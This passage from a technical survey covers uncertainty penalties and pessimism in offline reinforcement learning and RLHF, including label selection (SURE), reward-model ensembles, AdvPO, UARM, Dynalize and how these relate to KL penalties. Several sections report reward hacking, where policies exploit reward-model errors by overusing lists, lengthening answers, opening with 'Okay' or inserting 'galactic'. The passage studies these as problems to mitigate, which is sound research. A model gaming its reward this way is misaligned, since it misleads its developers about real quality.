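Lai and colleagues prove a bound with the same two parts, one for rewards and one for the rest of offline learning. In their comparison, for a kernel equivalent to d features, the reward part matches that of PDS. The other part is smaller by a factor of √d but larger by a factor of √T, because their method splits the data into T parts, one for each step of an episode. It is therefore smaller overall only if there are more features than steps.

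These rates also require data that cover every feature direction. Lai and colleagues show that such coverage is impossible for kernels with infinitely many directions, including the one in their experiments. Their bound in terms of the widths still holds for these kernels, but they don't prove how fast it shrinks.

Uncertainty can also be used to filter data. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned model of the environment to generate extra pairs of behaviours, and uses the reward predictor to predict which one in each pair a person would prefer. It keeps only the pairs on which the predictor is confident and its ensemble members agree. PDS instead keeps uncertain cases but lowers their reward.

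### A bound that shows which labels matter

PDS takes the labelled set as given. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies which transitions to label in a fixed dataset without rewards, given a budget of B labels. Its method, SURE (Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction), refits the PDS reward and retrains the policy after each batch of labels.

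Their starting point is a bound on the loss of the learned policy. With σ² = zᵀH⁻¹z and T as before, it is

loss ≤ Γ + 2kT√(average of σ² over the best policy's visits).

The first term, Γ, is the error in offline reinforcement learning that comes from having a finite dataset. The second is the general guarantee for pessimism, applied to a task with many steps. The proof is the same as before, except that the learned policy maximises the pessimistic reward only to within Γ.

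Labels affect only the second term of the bound, and only through transitions that the best policy visits. However, the claim that Γ does not depend on the labels rests on an informal step. Zhang and colleagues replace an average over the policy that is best for the pessimistic reward with the largest value in the dataset. This step is guaranteed to be valid only if that policy stays within the recorded behaviour.

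### The rule for choosing the next label

Under the linear model, the benefit of a label has an exact formula. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the best policy's visits. A label on a transition with features z reduces the average σ² by

zᵀH⁻¹ΣH⁻¹z / (1 + σ²).

The label's value does not appear in the formula, so a program can compute the gain before anyone gives the label.

If H again has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, and 90% of the best policy's visits have features (1, 0) and 10% have (0, 1), the average σ² is 0.9/100 + 0.1/4 = 0.034. One more label of the common kind lowers this average by 0.00009, and one of the rare kind lowers it by 0.005, about 56 times as much. If the best policy never visited the rare kind, labelling it would gain nothing, although its σ would be just as large.

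Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so SURE estimates them from the current policy. It begins with a small random set of labels and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the pessimistic reward to the labels so far and run offline reinforcement learning, which gives a policy and an estimated value for each transition.
2. Take the transitions with the highest values as targets.
3. For each unlabelled transition, predict the features of what the current policy would do afterwards, adding them up with less weight on later steps. These sums are the transition's successor features. Their overlap with the targets' features indicates whether the transition leads towards a target.
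4. Turn the overlaps into a probability distribution and mix in 10% of the data's own distribution. Call the result q.
5. Label the transitions with the highest score, q × σ²/(1 + σ²).

The 10% share guards against poor early estimates by keeping some weight on all behaviour in the dataset, but it cannot add behaviour that the dataset lacks.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the second term of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√B for a related rule that uses the exact gain and a fixed q. The proof does not cover SURE, which uses a simpler score and changes q every round. They chose the simpler score to save computing time, but by their own formulas for computing time, the saving is small when candidates far outnumber features, so the exact rule looks just as practical in that case.

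### Experiments with SURE

The first experiment used small artificial tasks that satisfy the linear assumptions exactly, with 32 or 48 states, eight features and 4,096 transitions. With 48 states, SURE and the exact rule each needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return a policy achieves when every transition is labelled, while random choice needed 132. With 32 states, SURE and the exact rule again needed 12 each, and random choice needed 36.

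The main experiments covered four larger tasks, with features learned from data. In TwoRooms, which has 15,000 transitions, the agent must navigate through a narrow doorway. The others are a medium maze with about 2 million transitions, a large maze with about 4 million, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with about 200,000. SURE labelled 64 transitions per round, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

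Every rule fed its labels into the same PDS reward and the same learning algorithm. Besides random choice, the alternatives were:

- each of SURE's two factors alone (reachability is q);
- a one-step rule, which favours transitions that lead directly to a high-value one;
- an information-directed rule, which looks for labels that help to tell which of several good policies is best.

The table gives the share of the dataset's states that each rule had to label to reach the 95% level.

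| Rule | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Information-directed | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| Reachability only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| One-step | 1.74% | 3.28% | 6.64% |
| Random | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

On TwoRooms, SURE needed 3.17%, also the lowest share of any rule. Choosing by uncertainty alone did little better than random choice in the mazes, where many uncertain places are far from any good route. Reachability alone came close to SURE at the 80% level in the medium maze (0.06% against 0.05%) but needed a much larger share at 95%.

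The advantage is smaller for modest goals on HalfCheetah, where SURE needed 0.30% to reach 80% and random choice needed 0.36%. With two other learning algorithms, tested on the medium maze and HalfCheetah, SURE needed between 4.4 and 13.7 times fewer labels than random choice to reach 90%. SURE also takes more computing time. In the large maze, it used about 20 times as much as random choice but needed about 30 times fewer labels to reach 90%.

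These savings may not carry over fully to human labelling. The labels were rewards recorded by a simulator, so they contained no human error or disagreement. The datasets are also very large, so even 0.15% of the large maze dataset is roughly 6,000 labels, which is a lot of work for people.

### Pessimistic policy, uncertainty-seeking labels

As σ rises, SURE lowers the reward for training the policy and raises the score for choosing which transitions to label. The two uses do not conflict, because every candidate for labelling is already in the dataset. Annotators can label an uncertain transition without a policy having to act on it, so a bad one wastes only a label. In RLHF, however, a policy usually has to write an uncertain response before anyone can label it, which is a reason to use separate policies for gathering labels and for deployment.

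SURE never adds σ to a reward and takes its targets from the pessimistic reward, so its labelling rule is not strictly optimistic. If a good part of the dataset has no labels near it, its transitions may all get a reward of 0, and they can become targets only if they lead to something that already has a positive reward. The random labels at the start and the 10% share in q give these transitions some chance of being labelled, but the chance is small if the dataset is large.

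## Uncertainty penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback

During RLHF, a language model keeps writing new responses, which nobody labels in most experiments. The reward predictor then has to score text unlike its training data, which leads to overoptimisation. Researchers penalise uncertainty mainly to prevent this. Depending on the method, the penalty changes the score of each response, the average reward of the policy, the size of a training update or the choice among finished responses.

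### The gold-reward test bed

Measuring overoptimisation requires the true reward at every stage of training, and collecting that many human judgements is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. Its score, the gold reward, counts as the truth. The experiment has four steps:

1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scores pairs of responses, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred one. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons.
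2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on the comparisons.
3. A policy optimises the score of one of the smaller models.
4. The gold model scores the policy's responses along the way, but the policy never trains on those scores.

Gao and colleagues used two optimisation methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and best-of-n sampling. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, changes the policy's weights. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

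In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed these formulas closely:

best-of-n: d(a − c × d), PPO: d(a − c × log d).

The constants a and c depend on the size of the reward model and the number of labels. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at a distance d = a/(2c) from the initial policy, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

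### Mean, worst member and variance

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the same kind of test bed to compare three ways of turning an ensemble's predictions into one reward:

- the mean, μ;
- the worst case, which is the lowest prediction of any member;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − λσ².

The mean is the greedy rule, and the other two are pessimistic. The table applies them to responses A, B and C from the first section. The worst case assumes five members whose predictions follow a bell curve, so the lowest prediction is typically about 1.2σ below the mean.

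| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | B |
| Worst of five members | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.03 | A |
| Mean − 0.5σ² | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.45 | B |
| Mean − 3σ² | 0.59 | 0.58 | −0.06 | A |

The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest prediction in the ensemble, has no coefficient to tune, but how far that prediction falls below the mean depends on how the members disagree. When four of five members agree, the lowest prediction is 0.5 standard deviations below the mean if the fifth member's prediction is higher, and 2 standard deviations below if it is lower. The rule avoids overestimating a response as long as at least one member does not overestimate it.

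The variance penalty equals kσ with k = λσ, so it penalizes small uncertainties relatively lightly and large ones heavily. Its size relative to μ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles μ but quadruples σ², so λ must be halved to keep the same choices. The next section explains the single formula that connects the three rules.

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The five reward models in each ensemble were trained on the same comparisons for 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seeds. Human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time, so in some experiments Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels.

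The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with a single reward model, all three rules raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The mean rule has no penalty, so averaging alone accounts for a good part of this improvement. The penalty made a clearer difference with noisy labels, where the mean rule overoptimised and the two pessimistic rules did not.

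In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, avoiding overoptimisation required β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, a policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward moved towards responses on which the members disagreed, and the ensemble's variance grew about 2.5-fold. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

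### A penalty from a cheaper ensemble

An ensemble of five full reward models takes five times the memory of one. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reduced the memory needed by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a large model's weights and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. The ensemble members share the frozen model, and each has its own corrections. In the larger of their two experiments, all the corrections together came to 1.25% of the model's parameters.

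Ensemble members that share almost all their weights tend to agree even when they are wrong, so Zhai and colleagues trained them to differ. They stacked the members' A matrices into one tall matrix. If all members are identical, this matrix has no more independent rows than a single member's A matrix. The number of independent rows is hard to optimise directly, so they added a training term that raises a proxy for it, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

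Their method, UP-RLHF, then trains the policy on

μ − k(σ − σ̄),

where σ̄ is the average uncertainty of all the responses so far. Subtracting σ̄ keeps the rewards on a steady scale and hardly affects which response is better. A KL penalty applies separately.

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold model with 6 billion parameters, and on an assistant's answers. On the summaries, the policy overoptimised when it trained on the mean of the diverse ensemble, and the uncertainty penalty prevented this. The uncertainty of an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose steeply early in training, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from those of an overoptimised policy. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually throughout training.

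Direct tests of the reward models gave less impressive results. For the assistant, accuracy rose from 68.5% for a single model to 72.0% for the diverse ensemble. The calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell only from 0.515 to 0.485 and so remained very large. Zhai and colleagues concede that the penalty can be too conservative about good responses that differ slightly from the training data.

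*UMM-RM* (2025) describes two other ways to save memory. One is to use an ensemble whose members share a network and differ only in their output layers, and the other is to average the weights of several reward models into one. The averaged model may be more reliable, but it has no members whose disagreement could serve as σ.

### Ensemble members share their errors

An ensemble's σ is useful only if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on a larger scale than earlier work. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then trained each one five times on the same human preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

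The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about the responses that optimisation selected, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. Given 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs picked different ones as the best more than half the time. Ensembles whose members differ only in the last stage of training, like those of Coste and colleagues, miss much of this disagreement.

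In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, a single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by a still larger reward model. Under the mean rule, an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one whose members came from five separate runs reached 90%. The pessimistic rules did slightly better with smaller models on one task, but the mean was usually best or close to it, so having diverse members mattered more than subtracting their disagreement.

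Even the most diverse ensembles did not prevent some kinds of overoptimisation. An assistant trained with one of these ensembles wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries became twice as long in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Training on individual members of the ensembles produced the same patterns.

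Each member's error can be written as s + eᵢ, where s is common to all members and eᵢ is specific to that member. Averaging reduces the effect of the eᵢ but leaves s unchanged, and σ misses s because it measures only the spread of the eᵢ. For example, five members might score a neatly formatted response D between 0.78 and 0.82, with μ at 0.80 and σ at about 0.014, when its true reward is 0.30. D has both a higher mean and a smaller σ than A, so the lower bound favours D for every k.

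Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward model ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the line between good and bad, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. A policy can therefore learn to produce responses on which all the reward models err in the same direction.

The larger reward model used as the judge had been trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they used a general language model as the judge instead. This is a reason for caution about gold-reward experiments in which a penalty appears to eliminate the problem, because the gold model is also a neural network and may share weaknesses with the smaller models that imitate it.

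### One worst-case reward for the whole policy

The methods described so far penalise each response separately. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, which computes a single penalty for the policy's average behaviour. AdvPO needs only one reward model. It uses the model's last-layer activations as the features z, and θ and H have the same roles as in the second section.

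AdvPO considers a confidence region, the set of all weights θ close enough to the estimate θ̂:

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂)) ≤ k.

The policy maximises its reward under the worst θ in this region. Rewards count relative to a set of reference responses, such as good answers from the dataset. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of the reference responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest possible advantage over the reference is

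θ̂ᵀg − k√(gᵀH⁻¹g),

and the weights that produce it are θ̂ − kH⁻¹g/√(gᵀH⁻¹g). Because this worst case has an explicit formula, a program does not have to search for it. Training can use the corresponding reward function, minus the usual KL penalty, and update it as the policy changes.

Like Xiong and colleagues' penalty on average features, this whole-policy penalty is less pessimistic than a separate penalty for each response, because a single θ cannot be the worst one for every response at once. Suppose H is the earlier matrix with 100 and 4 on its diagonal, k = 1, and the policy gives two responses equally often, whose features differ from the reference average by (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The width is 0.40 for each response, so separate penalties average 0.40. The average difference g is (0.6, 0), and its width is 0.06, because if the second weight is lower than its estimate, the first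 response is worse than predicted but the second is better by the same amount. If the policy gave only the first response, the whole-policy penalty would also be 0.40.

When the confidence region is valid and the reward is linear, the smaller penalty still gives a true lower bound on the policy's average reward, but individual responses can be much worse than predicted if others make up for them.

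The uncertainty estimate is questionable. The theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network and adds an unspecified constant to the error. Zhang and colleagues also build H from individual responses instead of the feature differences that Zhu and colleagues use, so the estimate can understate the uncertainty about features that both responses in a pair share.

In gold-reward experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty, PPO overoptimised on both datasets and AdvPO did not. Zhang and colleagues then trained on real human preferences and compared responses in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and people decided when its verdicts were inconsistent or it declared a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost, with the remaining cases being ties.

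| Opponent | Assistant answers (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% won, 20.0% lost | 75% won, 18% lost |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% won, 25.0% lost | 55% won, 39% lost |
| Same uncertainty, separate penalty per response | 36.0% won, 24.5% lost | 67% won, 30% lost |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% won, 30.5% lost | 74% won, 17% lost |

The reference responses explain much of AdvPO's success on summaries. AdvPO without them lost heavily to the full method, and PPO with them came much closer to the full method than ordinary PPO did. The best test of pessimism itself is the comparison between AdvPO and PPO with reference responses. AdvPO won on both datasets, but with so few prompts, either margin alone could be due to chance. The comparison with separate penalties does not show whether a whole-policy penalty is better, because only AdvPO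 used reference responses. Zhang and colleagues report no direct comparison between separate penalties and AdvPO without references.

### Smaller updates from uncertain rewards

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage,

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a single wrong score can distort the whole group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good answer 8 points and a long-winded one full of buzzwords 20. The group's four scores average 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long-winded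 one gets +1.66.

UARM gives less weight to uncertain scores. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward for each response instead of a single number. The median serves as the reward, and the distance between an upper and a lower quantile measures uncertainty. Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled responses to determine how far apart these two quantiles must be for the interval between them to contain the true label 90% of the time.

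The method then converts each interval width into a noise variance vᵢ and subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores. What remains is the signal variance S, an estimate of how much the true rewards differ. The new advantage is

S/(S + vᵢ) × (reward − group mean)/√S.

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long-winded answer and 1 for each of the others. The group's variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, so S is about 18. The long-winded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. The good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, so training discourages it slightly more. UARM does not change the group mean, which still includes the inflated score, so it can shrink an advantage but never reverse its sign.

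Unlike choosing by a lower bound, this weakens the update in both directions, so the policy also moves away less from a response with a low but uncertain score. The formula for noise divides the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645, but in a normal distribution that interval is twice 1.645 standard deviations wide. The formula therefore overstates the noise variance fourfold under its own assumption. If the average noise exceeds the group's variance, S is close to zero and the group has almost no effect on training.

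The interval reflects how much labels vary among similar responses, so it includes disagreement between labellers as well as missing labels. Its 90% guarantee holds for responses like those in the calibration set. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail when the policy produces responses unlike these.

The experiments test only the reward model, on three datasets. For each method, Pan and colleagues took the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in reward the method's predictions explained.

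| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best alternative | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 96% | 99% |

UARM identified reliable predictions slightly better than the strongest of a dozen other methods. Pan and colleagues leave policy training experiments to future work, so their claim that the method reduces reward hacking has no experimental support yet.

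### Caution when choosing among finished responses

Best-of-N sampling offers a simple place for a penalty, because the policy does not change. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unfamiliar a response is to the reward model. They take the activations of one of its layers and train a second, small network to predict them on typical responses from the policy. The network predicts well for text like its training data and poorly for unusual text. Their method, called caution, chooses the response with the highest

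predicted reward − multiple of the squared prediction error.

The second network needs prompts and sampled responses, but no labels. Researchers have long added the same kind of prediction error to the reward as a bonus, to make agents explore unfamiliar situations. Cautious methods subtract it as a penalty instead.

Yu and colleagues trained the network on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table gives accuracy when a policy with 3 billion parameters writes 512 responses to each problem.

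| Problems | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

When responses were ranked by reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% with fewer responses, then fell as the number grew. In one case, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long derivation with the wrong answer, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct response from 976th place to first.

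The last column of the table complicates the argument for pessimism. Choosing the most typical response, ignoring its predicted reward, was almost as good as the full method on GSM8K and better on the other two. With 512 responses, this reward model helped little, and it made results worse on the harder problems. The results are strong evidence that avoiding unusual responses helps when the reward model is poor, but they show less about how to combine a penalty with a good reward model.

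The penalty helped far less when the network predicted the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's activations. Larger networks predicted the activations better but gave slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K, between 78.4% and 80.2% at 512 responses, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the small ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor is also accurate on unusual responses and so no longer detects them.

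### Errors that come with no uncertainty

A predictor can also be wrong about familiar text. If labellers slightly prefer longer answers, or if good answers in the data often begin the same way, the predictor learns to reward length or that opening. More labels of the same kind would strengthen the pattern, so σ can be small, and even correct for the model in use, despite the error. No value of k fixes this, and finding such errors requires information from outside the predictor.

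Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, obtain this information from a language model that reads what the policy writes. Their method, Dynalize, works alongside ordinary training:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, their predicted rewards and whether training is currently reinforcing them.
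2. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and describes at most one new habit in words.
3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the current list of habits.
4. The training reward is the predicted reward minus 0.5 for each habit the response shows.
5. A habit leaves the list when none of the sampled responses show it any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. They measured quality with benchmarks that the model did not train on.

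| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, predicted reward kept rising while both benchmark scores fell from their peaks. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither pattern matters much in a single response, so both are hard to detect by scoring responses one at a time. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but Dynalize's advantage was slightly larger when a different model did the grading.

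Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They made about 15,000 new comparisons and added them to the original 30,000 or so. In each new comparison, the preferred response showed none of the known habits and the other response showed at least one. The new reward model was as accurate as the old one on test data, but the policy overoptimised it too, mostly through different habits. This suggests that fixing known errors in advance is not enough, because the policy learns to exploit others with further optimisation.

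Dynalize can only respond to a habit after it appears, so the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as fast as in ordinary training until the method added a penalty for it. An uncertainty penalty can discourage an unfamiliar response the first time it appears, but has no effect on a habit that the predictor confidently rewards. The two approaches might therefore work well together. Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with a reward model that had no penalty, so it is still unknown how Dynalize performs against an uncertainty penalty or combined with one.

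## How uncertainty penalties relate to the KL penalty

In PPO experiments, Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimisation only by combining an uncertainty penalty with a small KL penalty. The two penalties are often large on the same text, because text that the reference policy would rarely write often has few labels. However, either penalty can be large when the other is small.

### Improbable responses and unlabelled responses

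If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference policy gives that response with probability p, the KL divergence is log(1/p) and the KL penalty is β log(1/p). If the noise in a single label has a standard deviation of 1, a response with m labels has a σ of about 1/√m. The table compares the KL penalty with σ for β = 0.1.

| Reference probability | Labels | KL penalty | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
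| 10% | 400 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If a response is common but has few labels, the predictor may greatly overestimate its reward, and a KL penalty alone does little to stop the policy from favoring it. For a rare response with many labels, however, the KL penalty is needlessly large. People may have shown that the response is good, but the policy still receives a penalty of 0.69 for giving it.

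Both mismatches disappear if the labelled responses are a random sample from the reference policy. With 4,000 labels, a response with a reference probability of 10% gets about 400, and one with a probability of 0.1% gets about 4. The KL penalty can then substitute for pessimism, because it most discourages the responses with the fewest labels. It is an imperfect substitute because a hundred times as many labels would make every σ ten times smaller, but the KL penalty would stay the same unless developers lowered β.

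Developers often train a model on labels for other models' responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between responses from several language models, including GPT-4. A smaller model trained on these comparisons may assign low probability to many of the labelled responses, and may often produce kinds of responses that the labels do not cover.

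The KL penalty also helps the policy keep the useful abilities that the reference policy learned earlier, a purpose unrelated to labels.

### An effective reward that contains both σ and β

Hahami and colleagues connect the two penalties in one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a distribution, such as an ensemble's predictions, and look for a single effective reward r̃ to use in the KL-regularised objective. Below, E[…] is the average over this distribution.

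For a known reward, the best policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). If the reward is uncertain, one option is to average this factor over the plausible rewards and set the result equal to exp(r̃/β). This gives the optimistic effective reward:

r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)].

It is never below μ, because the exponential curve bends upwards, so high rewards raise the average more than low ones reduce it. Hahami and colleagues justify the averaging with Bayes' rule, treating the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the probability that a response counts as optimal, after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0.

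The objective J is linear in the reward, so averaging J over the plausible rewards replaces r with μ. The greedy policy, rather than an optimistic one, therefore maximises J on average.

For the pessimistic version, imagine an adversary who replaces the distribution of plausible rewards, F, with a less favourable one, G. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between the two, and the effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

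r̃ = min over G of { average of r under G + β × KL(G ‖ F) }.

The best choice for the adversary is to make G proportional to F × exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. With c = E[exp(−r/β)] as the normalising constant, log(G/F) equals −r/β − log c. The KL divergence is therefore −(average of r under G)/β − log c. Multiplying it by β and adding the average reward cancels the terms in r, which leaves

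r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This value is never above μ. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. The effective rewards are then:

| β | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

When β is large, the adversary is penalized so heavily for changing the distribution that both versions approach the mean. As β approaches zero, the pessimistic version approaches the lowest plausible reward. For an ensemble, these limits are the mean rule and the worst-case rule from the previous section. With K members, the pessimistic value is at most β log K above the lowest prediction, or 0.16 for five members at β = 0.1.

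The variance penalty comes from assuming that the plausible rewards follow a bell curve. For a normal distribution, E[exp(tr)] = exp(tμ + t²σ²/2), and setting t to 1/β or −1/β gives

r̃ = μ + σ²/(2β) for optimism and r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) for pessimism.

The coefficient on the variance is therefore λ = 1/(2β), which corresponds to a confidence multiplier of k = σ/(2β). This choice of λ also removes the dependence on reward scale, because if all rewards and β double, λ halves and the policy stays the same.

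The next table applies these formulas to responses A, B and C from the first section, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces each response a third of the time.

| Response | Pessimistic reward | Pessimistic policy | Greedy policy | Optimistic reward | Optimistic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 71% | 23% | 0.61 | 0.01% |
| B | 0.50 | 29% | 63% | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| C | −0.46 | 0.002% | 14% | 1.56 | 99.9% |

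C's share is now far smaller than the 1% it had with a penalty of one σ, because the multiplier k = σ/(2β) grows with σ. The multiplier is 0.25 for A, 1 for B and 2.25 for C.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C cannot be worth −0.46. The value is negative because the normal distribution allows rewards far below anything the ensemble predicts. Suppose instead that C's reward is equally likely to be 0.10 or 1.00, which gives the same μ and σ. The exact formula then gives 0.17, and C's share of the policy rises to about 1%.

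Hahami and colleagues show the same problem for an ensemble in which eight members give a response a high reward and two give it a low one. At small β, the variance formula gives a reward below the lowest of the ten predictions. They still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to outliers and tends to come out too high with few members. But small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members, the typical error in the variance at β = 0.1 would shift C's effective reward by about 0.7.

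β also need not have the same value in both uses. One sets the penalty for moving the policy away from the reference policy, and the other sets the penalty for moving the reward away from the predictor's estimate. Hahami and colleagues use the same number for simplicity but allow the second to be any multiple of the first. The shared β follows from the form of the optimal policy in the optimistic derivation, but it is a free choice in the pessimistic one.

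Using one value can also make the choice between A and B depend almost entirely on σ. With β = 0.01, the KL coefficient that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, and the penalty would be 0.125 for A and 2.0 for B.

### Why a logarithmic penalty can be too weak

Suppose all n labels are for responses sampled from the reference policy, which is the most favourable case for the KL penalty. A response with reference probability p then has about np labels, so its σ is about 1/√(np). When p falls tenfold, σ grows by a factor of 3.2, but the KL penalty at β = 0.1 increases by only 0.23. As p falls from 10% to 0.001%, σ grows a hundredfold and the KL penalty grows fivefold.

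If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so a large enough β would still outweigh the error. For a response with about one expected label, p is 1/n and β must be at least 1/log n, which is 0.11 for 10,000 labels and 0.07 for a million. A β of this size makes the policy insensitive to real differences. At β = 0.1, if two responses are equally probable under the reference policy and one is better by 0.05, the policy chooses the better one over the other only 62% of the time.

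Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove this dilemma formally in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their basic example has one prompt, four responses and two candidate reward functions, the first of which is true.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward function 1 (true) | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare X | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare Y | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
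| Poor | just under 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

About 14% of the time, n comparisons between responses from the reference policy include neither X nor Y. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may select the second. No method could identify X as best from these data, but a good method should do about as well as always giving the safe response, which has many labels.

With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-regularised policy gives Y 96% of the time, because Y has a predicted reward of 1 and a KL penalty of only 0.38, while the safe response has a predicted reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.03. Raising β to 0.15 avoids this error and reduces the loss relative to the safe response from 0.48 to 0.03.

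Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, for which the safe response is only slightly better than the others. A β large enough for the first prompt makes the policy too random on the second. They prove that, with at least some fixed probability, the KL-regularised policy loses at least a constant times 1/log n, whatever the value of β. Going from a thousand labels to a million halves 1/log n, while 1/√n, the usual rate for pessimistic methods, falls by a factor of 32.

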